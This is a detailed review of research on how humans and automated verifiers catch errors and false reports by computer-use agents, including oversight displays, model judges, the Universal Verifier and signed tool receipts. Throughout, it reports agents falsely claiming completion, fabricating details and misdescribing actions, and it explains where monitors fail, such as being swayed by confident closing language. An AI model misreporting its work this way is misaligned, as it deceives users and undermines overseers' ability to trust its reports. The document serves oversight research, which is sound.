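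Operator's good record may not apply to other agents or websites. In *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*, a benchmark of 700 tasks, dark patterns steered agents to the harmful outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models were more susceptible.

### Does more involvement help?

Tang and colleagues tested only one form of supervision. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

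Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies. But once such an action was visible, these strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that they needed to make a decision.

Suppose a user supervising the museum errand has approved a plan that includes the step "choose Saturday 14 November". Approving the plan may make a wrong date less likely. But if the agent clicks on the 15th anyway, the user still has to notice the wrong number among many small changes on the screen, and a pause button doesn't help with that.

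### Sidekick: staying informed while doing something else

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, tested a display for people who do other work while the agent runs. Sidekick isn't an agent itself, but shows the user what an agent is doing:

- *While the user works elsewhere*, a small window shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour. After each action, a second model compares screenshots from before and after it to judge whether the action worked. More than three consecutive failures turn the window yellow, more than six orange, and more than eight red, at which point Sidekick pauses the agent.
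- *When the user returns*, Sidekick replays the agent's actions with a spoken summary. The agent waits until the replay ends.
- *While the user watches*, a voice reads out the agent's plans, and markers show where it clicks and what it types.

Thirty people with a mean age of 22.6 solved arithmetic problems while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The agent had instructions to fill each column of 16 entries and then introduce two random errors. Participants gained 3 points for a correct entry and lost 12 for a wrong one, and they gained or lost 1 point for each arithmetic answer. They had eight sessions of eight minutes, two in each of four conditions: doing both tasks by hand, following the agent through an ordinary chat, using the chat with a small text window, and using Sidekick.

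| Condition | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Spreadsheet errors | Seconds per look at the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 115.2 | – | – | – |
| Chat | 148.4 | 78.9 | 2.51 | 12.8 |
| Chat and text window | 138.6 | 68.9 | 2.32 | 10.5 |
| Sidekick | 162.4 | 98.4 | 1.31 | 8.6 |

With Sidekick, participants ended up with about half as many spreadsheet errors as with the chat. They didn't look at the agent significantly more often or for longer, and their arithmetic was no worse. Their total scores were also higher than with the chat, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Participants did no better with the text window than with the chat, and one said the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

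Twenty-one participants said Sidekick's colours showed them the agent's state. But a single wrong score might never change the colour, because it turns yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row. Participants may instead have found the planted errors through the replay. Chang and colleagues didn't test the features separately, so it's unclear which one helped.

Participants were about equally confident of completing both tasks accurately with all three displays, although they left nearly twice as many errors with the chat. They also rated the workload similarly for all three, and lower than for working by hand. The errors were fairly easy to check because participants had a table of the correct scores. An undisclosed assumption, like the estimated youth price at the aquarium, would be harder to find because the user has no such table.

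### What a confirmation request shows

An agent can also interrupt the user only when it needs a decision. A good confirmation request for the museum tickets would show the date, the number of tickets and the $46 total before the agent pays. The user could then catch a wrong date without having watched the earlier steps. But if the agent asks only "Continue to payment?", the user has to open the browser to find out what they are approving.

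Even a detailed request leaves a lot out, and may not mention the 4 p.m. entry slot or the trial membership. Approving a plan reveals even less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. Approving steps separately can also hide their combined effect. The conventional prompt used as a baseline in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows reviewers neither the action's exact settings nor what the agent did before.

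File-handling agents, which are not GUI agents, have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with such agents. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

People also learn to click away frequent requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before testing a permission system for agents that call tools. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Tang's participants, by contrast, almost always examined an explicit request, but they supervised only eight short recordings each and knew researchers were observing them.

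If agents asked for approval less often, users would have more attention for each request. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the possible harm, with previews or approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that agents prefer actions the user can undo, such as saving an email as a draft. The user can then read the draft before sending it, instead of relying on the agent's description.

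### Why an approved action doesn't make the report true

Tang and colleagues measured whether people avoided a bad action, not whether they recognised a false statement. A user can correctly approve the $46 payment and still receive a false report, for example if the session then expires before the museum records the order.

A confirmation request can also contain a false statement. If the agent says, "This is the cheapest Saturday ticket. Shall I buy it?", the user may approve because they believe the first sentence. The agent can then mention the approval in its final report, making it seem that the user checked the claim even though nobody compared the prices.

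Watching the agent can expose false reports if the user watches until the end. Yin and colleagues describe two runs in which evidence against the agent's final message was on the screen when the agent sent it. In one, the page still showed a status of "pending". In the other, it showed several items with the same rating as the one the agent had picked. A user looking at the last screen could have caught either mistake, but a user who had turned away after approving the last action would have seen only the message.

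Invented details are harder to catch by watching. To recognise that the agent made up the museum's refund deadline, a watcher would have to remember that none of the pages had mentioned refunds. Someone who missed even one page couldn't be sure, and would have to search the trace or the museum's website.

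## Do better displays of the evidence help people find errors?

Several teams have built displays designed to make the evidence behind an agent's answer easier to find. People using these displays were often faster and more confident, but they caught few additional errors. In the most direct test with a GUI agent, participants caught no more errors than with the ordinary trace.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

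After seeing people miss errors in Magentic-UI's long trace, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for their second study. Each summarised a finished run and linked to screenshots with the relevant parts marked in yellow:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* display was a short text with the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshot.
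- The *specification* was a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met according to its own trace. Below that was a list of the agent's assumptions.

Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged nine finished runs, three with each display. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. Two of the three outputs for each display were wrong. Participants could judge an output correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. They could also open the full trace.

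| Display | Correct judgments of wrong outputs | Correct judgments of right outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. With so few judgments, the 95% confidence intervals for the flowchart (about 22% to 59%) and the specification (about 45% to 81%) overlap. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

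Participants also took the longest with the specification, although the times include thinking aloud and typing answers. They turned to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display, so some of the specification's advantage may come from the extra checking. Participants ranked Magentic-UI's full trace as the best display for checking because of its detail, but they liked it least overall.

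### When the process looks reasonable

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible sequence of steps can still contain an error. In the museum errand, a flowchart might read "open the ticket page, choose the date, read the price, report the total". It would look the same whether the agent read the Saturday price or the weekday price. A flowchart is more useful when the agent skips a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required.

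Experienced developers take a similar shortcut by treating a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

Supporting evidence could also persuade people to accept wrong outputs. One participant accepted one because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Checking this way misses any criterion the user hasn't thought of, such as whether an aquarium has a separate price for residents. Some participants also skipped screenshots when a claim had several, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

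Because the display left out the process, some participants couldn't tell where the items in the specification belonged in the run, and one said the context was "very torn apart". So in their third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full trace.

### The same number of errors caught, with more confidence

The third study had twelve new participants from a large technology firm. Each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Two of the four outputs in each set were wrong. The order of the displays and the tasks paired with each varied across participants, so that neither display had an advantage from easier tasks or practice.

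The new display added a link to the relevant website and highlights in the text and screenshots. Clicking an item in the checklist took the participant to the matching place in the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Participants judged 73% of outputs correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display. The paper doesn't state how many wrong outputs they caught, but this can be worked out from its averages. Twelve people judged four outputs each with each display, giving 48 judgments per display, 24 of them on wrong outputs. The accuracy figures therefore correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments.

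The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how these divide. With the ordinary trace, average confidence was 3.54 for caught errors, 3.64 for missed errors, 5.05 for right outputs that participants accepted and 1.50 for right outputs that they rejected. These averages fit 13, 11, 22 and 2 judgments, and together they give the published overall average:

(13 × 3.54 + 11 × 3.64 + 22 × 5.05 + 2 × 1.50) / 48 ≈ 4.17.

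The same method works for the new display, and the counts also reproduce the published average times for both displays. The table's counts are therefore reconstructed, while the times and ratings come from the paper.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
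| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in caught errors | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in missed errors | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence in right outputs accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

By this reconstruction, participants caught 54% of the errors with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants wrongly rejected two correct outputs with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

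With the ordinary trace, participants were much more confident when they accepted a right output than when they accepted a wrong one (5.05 compared with 3.64), so feeling unsure gave them some reason to look again. With the new display, the two ratings were almost the same (4.71 and 4.82), so their confidence no longer helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

All of this rests on very few judgments. The researchers report effects as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

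- For overall accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The new display could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better.
- For the time taken to catch an error, g was −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12. People were faster in this sample, but the interval includes no difference.
- For confidence in missed errors, g was 0.85, with an interval from about zero to 1.88. The rise could be negligible or very large.

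The equal counts of 13 also don't prove that the displays work equally well. Even if all the judgments were independent, a true difference of about 26 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with these counts. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. The researchers suggest this may have evened out the results, since a person who repeats the whole task depends less on the display.

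### Why a green check mark can mislead

In the third study, the researchers gave a requirement a green check mark if the agent wrote in its trace that it had met the requirement, even if that was wrong. The mark looks like the result of an independent check, but it only repeated the agent's account. In the museum errand, "Tickets are for Saturday 14 November" would get a check mark if the agent wrote that it had chosen that date but had clicked on the 15th.

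This was a fair way to test the display, because a system that relies on the agent's account would make the same mistake. The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test the display without check marks. One participant accepted the result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them. The check marks made another participant more sceptical, because they made the system look completely certain.

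Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their experiment with coding agents that users need help recognising when the evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. A check mark based on the agent's word could make this harder to recognise. A display could instead label outcomes known only from the agent as "reported by the agent" and use a check mark only when a screenshot or the actual state confirms the outcome. None of the studies described here compares these two designs.

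People made the highlights and checklists in both studies by hand. They chose the relevant passages, and in the second study they retook screenshots that didn't show the evidence. An automatic version would add its own errors, so the results don't show how well a finished product would work.

Systems that select evidence automatically can miss relevant pages or pick the wrong ones. HANSEL, a display for web agents by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to pick out the pages and passages behind an answer. On 96 tasks, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were correct. Of the 532 passages it highlighted, 84% were valid. The model sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

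*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for a browser extension that highlights evidence. On multi-step tasks, the extension's model found 53% of the evidence that annotators had marked, and 47% of what it selected was correct. A user who checked only the highlighted passages could easily miss a passage that exposed an error.

### Other displays tested in 2026

HANSEL's display includes live versions of the web pages behind an answer, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In one run, the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could change the location on the live page and keep the student filter and price order.

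In Zhang and colleagues' study, fourteen participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL (68%) and 17 of 28 with the ordinary display (61%). Overall accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference could be due to chance. HANSEL more clearly improved speed, reducing the average time for a correct answer from 168 seconds to 130. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks, but others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

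The PageGuide study was much larger, with 92 students. Each judged eight answers, some about a single long web page and others from tasks with several steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Participants recognised 70% of wrong answers when they had highlights and references to the evidence, and 60% when they didn't. Their accuracy across all answers rose from 65% to 77%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

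However, Nguyen and colleagues compared PageGuide with a version that lacked its highlights and references and, on the tasks with several steps, its screenshots too. One participant had to guess that the third item in the cart was the orange the agent should have bought. The result is good evidence that people judge answers better when they can see what the answers are based on. Because the study didn't test an ordinary full trace, it is weaker evidence that PageGuide would beat one like Magentic-UI's, which already includes screenshots.

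Single-page questions also remained difficult with highlights. Participants judged 53% of those answers correctly without highlights, which is close to chance, and 62% with them. Time spent on wrong answers barely changed (76 seconds without highlights and 77 with them). The paper reports that the overall average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds, but its averages for both kinds of task are higher than the overall average, with and without highlights, so the time saving is uncertain.

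Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, organise the display around results instead of the agent's steps. Their prototype, TaskVM, has columns for what the user wants, what must stay unchanged, and what the application currently shows. For the museum errand, the user could ask for two tickets on 14 November and specify that the account must not gain a membership. If the application then showed a free trial, the user could see the conflict without reading the trace. A separate program, not the agent, decides whether the task is complete, but it relies on the visible screen, so a false "Saved" message could still mislead it.

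In a study with 37 people, participants trusted the agent more and felt more able to recover from problems when they used TaskVM than when they used a chat interface. Both conditions showed recorded runs with the same outcomes, so the agent had performed no better with TaskVM. These results don't show whether people caught more errors.

A display can also help people understand a run without helping them judge its result. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a display for long-running research agents, not GUI agents. Its eight participants answered 93% of questions about the runs correctly, compared with 80% using an existing dashboard. The questions covered details such as what the agent had done, how long each part took and what files it produced. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still accept a false claim in the final report.

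### What a display should include

The studies give some support for showing four things that an ordinary list of actions tends to hide. For the museum errand, they might look like this:

- **Assumptions:** entry at 4 p.m.; the $50 limit covers both tickets.
- **Looked for but not found:** the refund deadline.
- **Not consulted:** other ticket sellers.
- **Live page:** a link to the order in the user's museum account.

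Participants in the second study particularly liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the third study, one participant appreciated seeing that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when others were possible. They would have had to read a lot of text in the ordinary trace to find that. But an agent can leave assumptions out of its list, and two participants worried about missing details when the list was short or empty.

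Listing an assumption also leaves the user to work out what difference it makes. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of the alternatives instead, using an agent that analyses data rather than operating a GUI. The 48 participants stated their belief about a question before and after seeing the agent's analysis. Some saw one defensible analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several analyses based on different choices. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range.

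Participants rarely thought of alternative analyses themselves. Seeing several took more mental effort, and showing nine helped little more than showing three. For the aquarium, this suggests showing the resident and non-resident savings side by side instead of the note "assumed non-resident". A parent who sees both figures can pick the right one even if they didn't know that residency mattered.

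The argument for showing what the agent couldn't find is based mainly on participants' comments. One said that only the specification had revealed missing information, while the flowchart and citation display gave an impression of confidence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) finds a similar problem in research-report agents, which are not GUI agents. When a request lacks details, they may give a well-cited answer to a different question, usually without signalling that anything was missing.

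HANSEL could expose some fabrications in the same way. One agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from general knowledge, with no page to support its claim. HANSEL's list of evidence pages would be empty, which would be easier to notice than one unsupported sentence in a fluent report. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an example and didn't test whether users would notice.

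Sources the agent didn't consult are harder to display. Three participants in the third study wondered whether Magentic-UI had missed more reliable sources, and another said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. An agent could list search results it didn't open or sections it skipped, but not pages it never encountered. In the tuna task from the first study, a line reading "appetizer section not opened" would have pointed users to the missing recipes.

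Links to live pages have the strongest evidence behind them, at least for speed. In HANSEL's test, participants finished half of their correct checks without leaving the display, compared with 5% when they used the ordinary display. The link should lead to a page that shows whether the claim is true. For the museum purchase, that page is the order in the user's account, since the ticket page would look the same whether or not the payment went through.

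Adding all this to a full trace could make it even harder to read. Six of the twelve participants in the third study found that the new display took time to learn, and five still found there was an overwhelming amount to check. One participant in the second study suggested highlighting unverified requirements and ordering the assumptions by importance. The 4 p.m. entry time would then appear near the top, where a user with only a few seconds might see it.

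## Can software check the report instead?

In the most direct test of a better display, people still accepted nearly half of the wrong outputs. A program can go through every screenshot of every run, so several teams have built software to check agents' work. They use three methods:

- *Inspecting the actual state*: a program looks at the file, database or account that the agent was supposed to change.
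- *Judging the trajectory*: a language model reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent completed the task.
- *Matching claims to a record*: a program compares each statement in the final report with a log of what the agent did and what came back.

The table shows what each method needs and what it can catch at best.

| Method | Access it needs | False completion | Fabrication | Misread or wrongly selected fact | Undisclosed assumption | Misdescribed action |
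|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the actual state | The file, database or account, and a rule for what it should contain | Yes | No | If it affected the outcome | If the rule covers it | No |
| Judge the trajectory | Screenshots, actions and final report | If a screenshot shows the outcome | Yes | If the right value is on the screen | Sometimes | Yes |
| Match claims to a record | A log that the agent can't alter, including results | If the log includes the outcome | Yes | If the log includes the value | Rarely | Yes |

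### Inspecting the actual state

For the museum errand, a program with access to the ticket database could look for one paid order of two tickets for 14 November, costing less than $50, with no new membership on the account. The program never reads the agent's report, so it would catch a false claim of completion however convincing the report was, but it would miss an invented refund deadline.

Benchmarks can check this way because researchers control the software and know the right result in advance. Ordinary users have neither advantage. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that OSWorld needs a hand-written script for every task and that even a small interface change can break one. The museum is also unlikely to give a customer's software access to its database.

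A program can still check the result by looking at the screen again, as a careful user would. TaskVM, the prototype in which users list what they want and what must stay unchanged, does this. After the agent acts, a separate model takes new screenshots and checks them against both lists. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so an order placed before the run wouldn't count.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks and scored it against the actual state, which was hidden from both the agent and the verifier. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks (58%). The same model did so in 18 when it worked directly from screenshots, and in 17 when it planned first. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance. TaskVM also took 2.2 times as long as working directly from screenshots. The paper doesn't report how many of TaskVM's 15 failures the verifier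 had approved, which is what a user would most want to know. The agent and the verifier ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so both could misread a screen in the same way. Yang and colleagues also note that a page showing a changed booking date, even if read correctly, doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund.

Participants in TaskVM's user study trusted it more than the chat interface (5.54 compared with 4.36 out of 7), but it's unclear whether they also understood the task better. They correctly answered 85% of questions about the task's state with TaskVM and 73% with the chat. Only eight people answered such questions in both conditions, too few to establish a difference.

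### Judging a run from its screenshots

The macOS study by Sumyk and Kosovan tested a very simple judge, a model that receives the task and the final screenshot, then answers "done" or "not done" with a short reason. The test covered 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in Mac applications. Five models served as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all five are old by now. They agreed with human labels in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the judge and on which of three agents had attempted the task.

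When the judge labeled a task "not done", the agent received the reason and tried once more. This raised success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt, because the baseline was the first attempt alone. Retrying is also risky, because if the judge wrongly rejects a finished purchase, the agent may buy the tickets again.

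The final screenshot may also lack the evidence. It could show the museum's confirmation page but not the pre-ticked membership box from an earlier page. This judge never reads the final report, so it can't check whether the agent described the result correctly.

Two other judges receive more of the run, but each lacks something needed to check a report. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions, so it may miss a false claim about what the agent did. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. Leaving out the answer protects WebJudge from a persuasive report but also prevents it from catching a misreported figure.

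### How Microsoft's Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, uses the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. It works roughly like this:

1. **Write the criteria.** A model reads the user's request, but not the run, and writes a scoring sheet. For the museum errand, the criteria might be the right date, two tickets and a total under $50. Some criteria are conditional, such as "if Saturday is sold out, report that", and count only if the condition applies.
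2. **Score the agent's account.** A model scores each criterion using only the agent's actions and words.
3. **Match screenshots to criteria.** A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The verifier keeps the most relevant few for each one.
4. **Score again with the evidence.** A model describes what those screenshots show and rescores the criteria. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
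5. **Look for side effects.** A separate pass searches for lasting changes that the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the cart.
6. **Give two verdicts.** The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A final step lists the errors and where they occurred. A typical run with 47 screenshots takes more than 60 model calls.

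The order of the steps matters because, in early versions, a model that wrote and scored the criteria in one go tended to choose criteria that the agent had met. Models also invent requirements. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed under an earlier scoring sheet, which included points for ticket information and web links that the user hadn't requested. It scored 5 out of 6 and passed under the improved sheet. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement to better criteria.

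Scoring twice helps expose fabrications. A model that sees the screenshots may use them to support a claim the agent had no basis for, so a claim that gets different scores in the two rounds needs a closer look.

The process and outcome scores can differ a lot. Of 597 runs by an agent using GPT-5 on the WebTailBench benchmark, 64% passed on process and 40% on outcome. For someone reading "I bought your tickets", the outcome score is the relevant one.

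### How many failures get through

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on two sets of runs, released as CUAVerifierBench. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small agent model from Microsoft. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the internal set first, then the figure for the Browserbase set. The first column of figures is the verifier false positive rate, and the last is a measure of agreement with people, explained below.

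| Judge | Model | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

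The paper reports that the Universal Verifier passes close to 0% of failed runs, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. But the older judges ran on older models. With GPT-5.2, they passed far fewer failed runs, though they also rejected more successful ones. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed runs in the internal set, not much better than the 45% for WebVoyager's judge with the same model. Its low rate seems to require both its procedure and a strong model.

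The 1% is probably optimistic, and the 8% from the Browserbase set is a safer guide. The first author refined the verifier over 32 experiments, using its agreement with the internal labels to guide the changes. Judging by the published rates, only about 59 of the internal runs had failed, so 1% means the verifier passed at most one of them in a typical test.

More than a third of the Universal Verifier's passes on the Browserbase runs would be wrong, even though it passes only about 8% of failed runs. The rates imply that people judged only about 18 of the 106 runs successful. The verifier would pass about 12 of those and about 7 of the 88 failures. For WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, about three-quarters of passes would be wrong. Both shares would be lower with an agent that succeeded more often.

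AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts, provides an earlier baseline. According to Rosset and colleagues, no model judge tested on it had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked successful were failures by the experts' labels. Those labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs labeled successful, and the expert rejected eight. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot.

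### What agreement with people shows

Two judges can agree often just because most runs fail. Suppose each calls 20% of runs successful at random. They will agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of runs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two judges agree on 84% of runs and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

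On the Browserbase runs, the verifier's kappa with people was 0.58, while two human annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth of the runs, which limits how well any verifier can do, because no single verdict can match both of them. On this evidence, the verifier looks about as good as another human annotator.

However, the 0.58 relies on labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. They first judged each run without it, then read the verdict and its reasons and said whether they agreed. The verifier's kappa against the blind labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators at that stage. The verifier's kappa rose to 0.63 when Rosset and colleagues used the later labels. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore holds only for labels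 that the verifier may have influenced.

Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6%) after reading the verifier's reasons, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. Some were clearly corrections, such as the one involving UPS services that appeared in no screenshot. In another case, the agent set a "weekly" filter on one house-cleaning platform but recommended a provider from a different source, with no evidence that the provider offered weekly cleaning. The annotator had initially treated the filter as proof.

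Other changes could reflect deference to a confident explanation. The researchers couldn't separate the two kinds of change because they didn't show any annotators a fluent but wrong critique. Still, a reason that points to a screenshot is more useful than a bare verdict, because the user can look at the screenshot.

### Why other model judges did so badly

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study of tool-calling and coding agents, is much more pessimistic about model judges. Five models read customer-service runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task, and the study converted each answer into a suspicion score. It then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

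No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the five prompts, or even with the full task specification. Simple text classifiers, trained on labelled runs to detect words that tend to accompany false success, scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks.

The study attributes the judges' poor performance to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated runs ending in a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than runs ending in an admission of failure. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since an admission is good evidence of failure. In a small test that gives more direct evidence, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in about 20–25% of cases. But deleting the closing message helped only a little. The best judge improved from 0.58 to 0.64, and one judge got worse. Confident language therefore seems to explain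 only part of the judges' poor performance.

The classifiers can mark a run as worth reviewing, but they don't verify its claims either and can't identify which one is wrong. They scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

Two of the study's other comparisons make the judges look worse than the evidence warrants:

- By flagging 10% of runs, a classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. With so many to find, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have found only about 22% of them.
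- In the AppWorld test with coding agents, the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier 0.95. But every run in that test had failed, and the task was to separate false claims from admissions. A judge that correctly and equally confidently called every run a failure would have scored 0.5.

The results also conflict less with those of Rosset and colleagues when both are put on the same scale. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of successes that a judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects. By this measure, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o scores about 0.65 on both sets of runs, much like the best judge in the customer-service test. The Universal Verifier scores about 0.84 on the internal set and 0.81 on the Browserbase set, but only about 0.67 against the blind labels. An ordinary judge performs about equally badly in both studies, but it is uncertain how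 much the Universal Verifier's longer procedure improves on an ordinary judge.

Differences between the tests may explain some of the rest. Screenshots give a verifier evidence not written by the agent, although most of the customer-service judges also saw the tools' replies, which serve a similar purpose. The customer-service test included only failures in which the agent claimed success, which are likely the hardest to spot, while Rosset and colleagues included failures of every kind.

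The studies also used different standards of truth. In the customer-service test, a program checked the final state of the system. In the other study, the annotators saw the same run that the verifier saw. If a website showed a false "Saved" message, the annotators and the verifier could both pass the run, and the result would count as agreement. Neither study tested the other's method on its own runs.

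A verifier that gives a score also needs a cut-off for flagging runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs with known outcomes to choose a cut-off that limits how many successful runs are wrongly flagged. The paper isn't about GUI agents, but its method accepts scores from any verifier. It needs at least 59 successful past runs to keep wrong flags to at most 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence. The standard version doesn't limit how many failures the verifier misses, and a weak verifier would still miss most of them.

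### Matching claims to receipts

A program can also check a report by identifying what each claim is based on, without judging the whole run. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does this for agents that call software tools rather than operate a GUI.

In NabaOS, a separate program runs each tool the agent requests and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names or prices. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. In its answer, the model labels each claim with a category, such as a direct result, an inference or a statement from an outside source, and names the receipt behind it. NabaOS then compares the claims with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, NabaOS flags the claim.

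Basu tested the system on 1,200 simulated answers with planted errors and 600 without. The detection rates were:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

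NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because each kind was equally common. The errors in the test were planted, and real ones may be subtler. NabaOS also relies on the model to label its own inferences correctly, and some models left out the labels in up to 15% of answers.

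Receipts are particularly useful for catching misdescribed actions. If an agent falsely claimed to have compared the museum's price with two resellers' prices, the receipts for those checks would be missing. A misleading paraphrase is harder to catch because a receipt contains only selected facts.

For a GUI agent, a receipt would need to include the museum's response, such as an order number, as well as the click on "Pay". It would still have the same weakness as a screenshot, because a false "Saved" message would produce a valid receipt. Basu acknowledges that the receipts show only that a claim matches what a tool returned, not that the tool was right.

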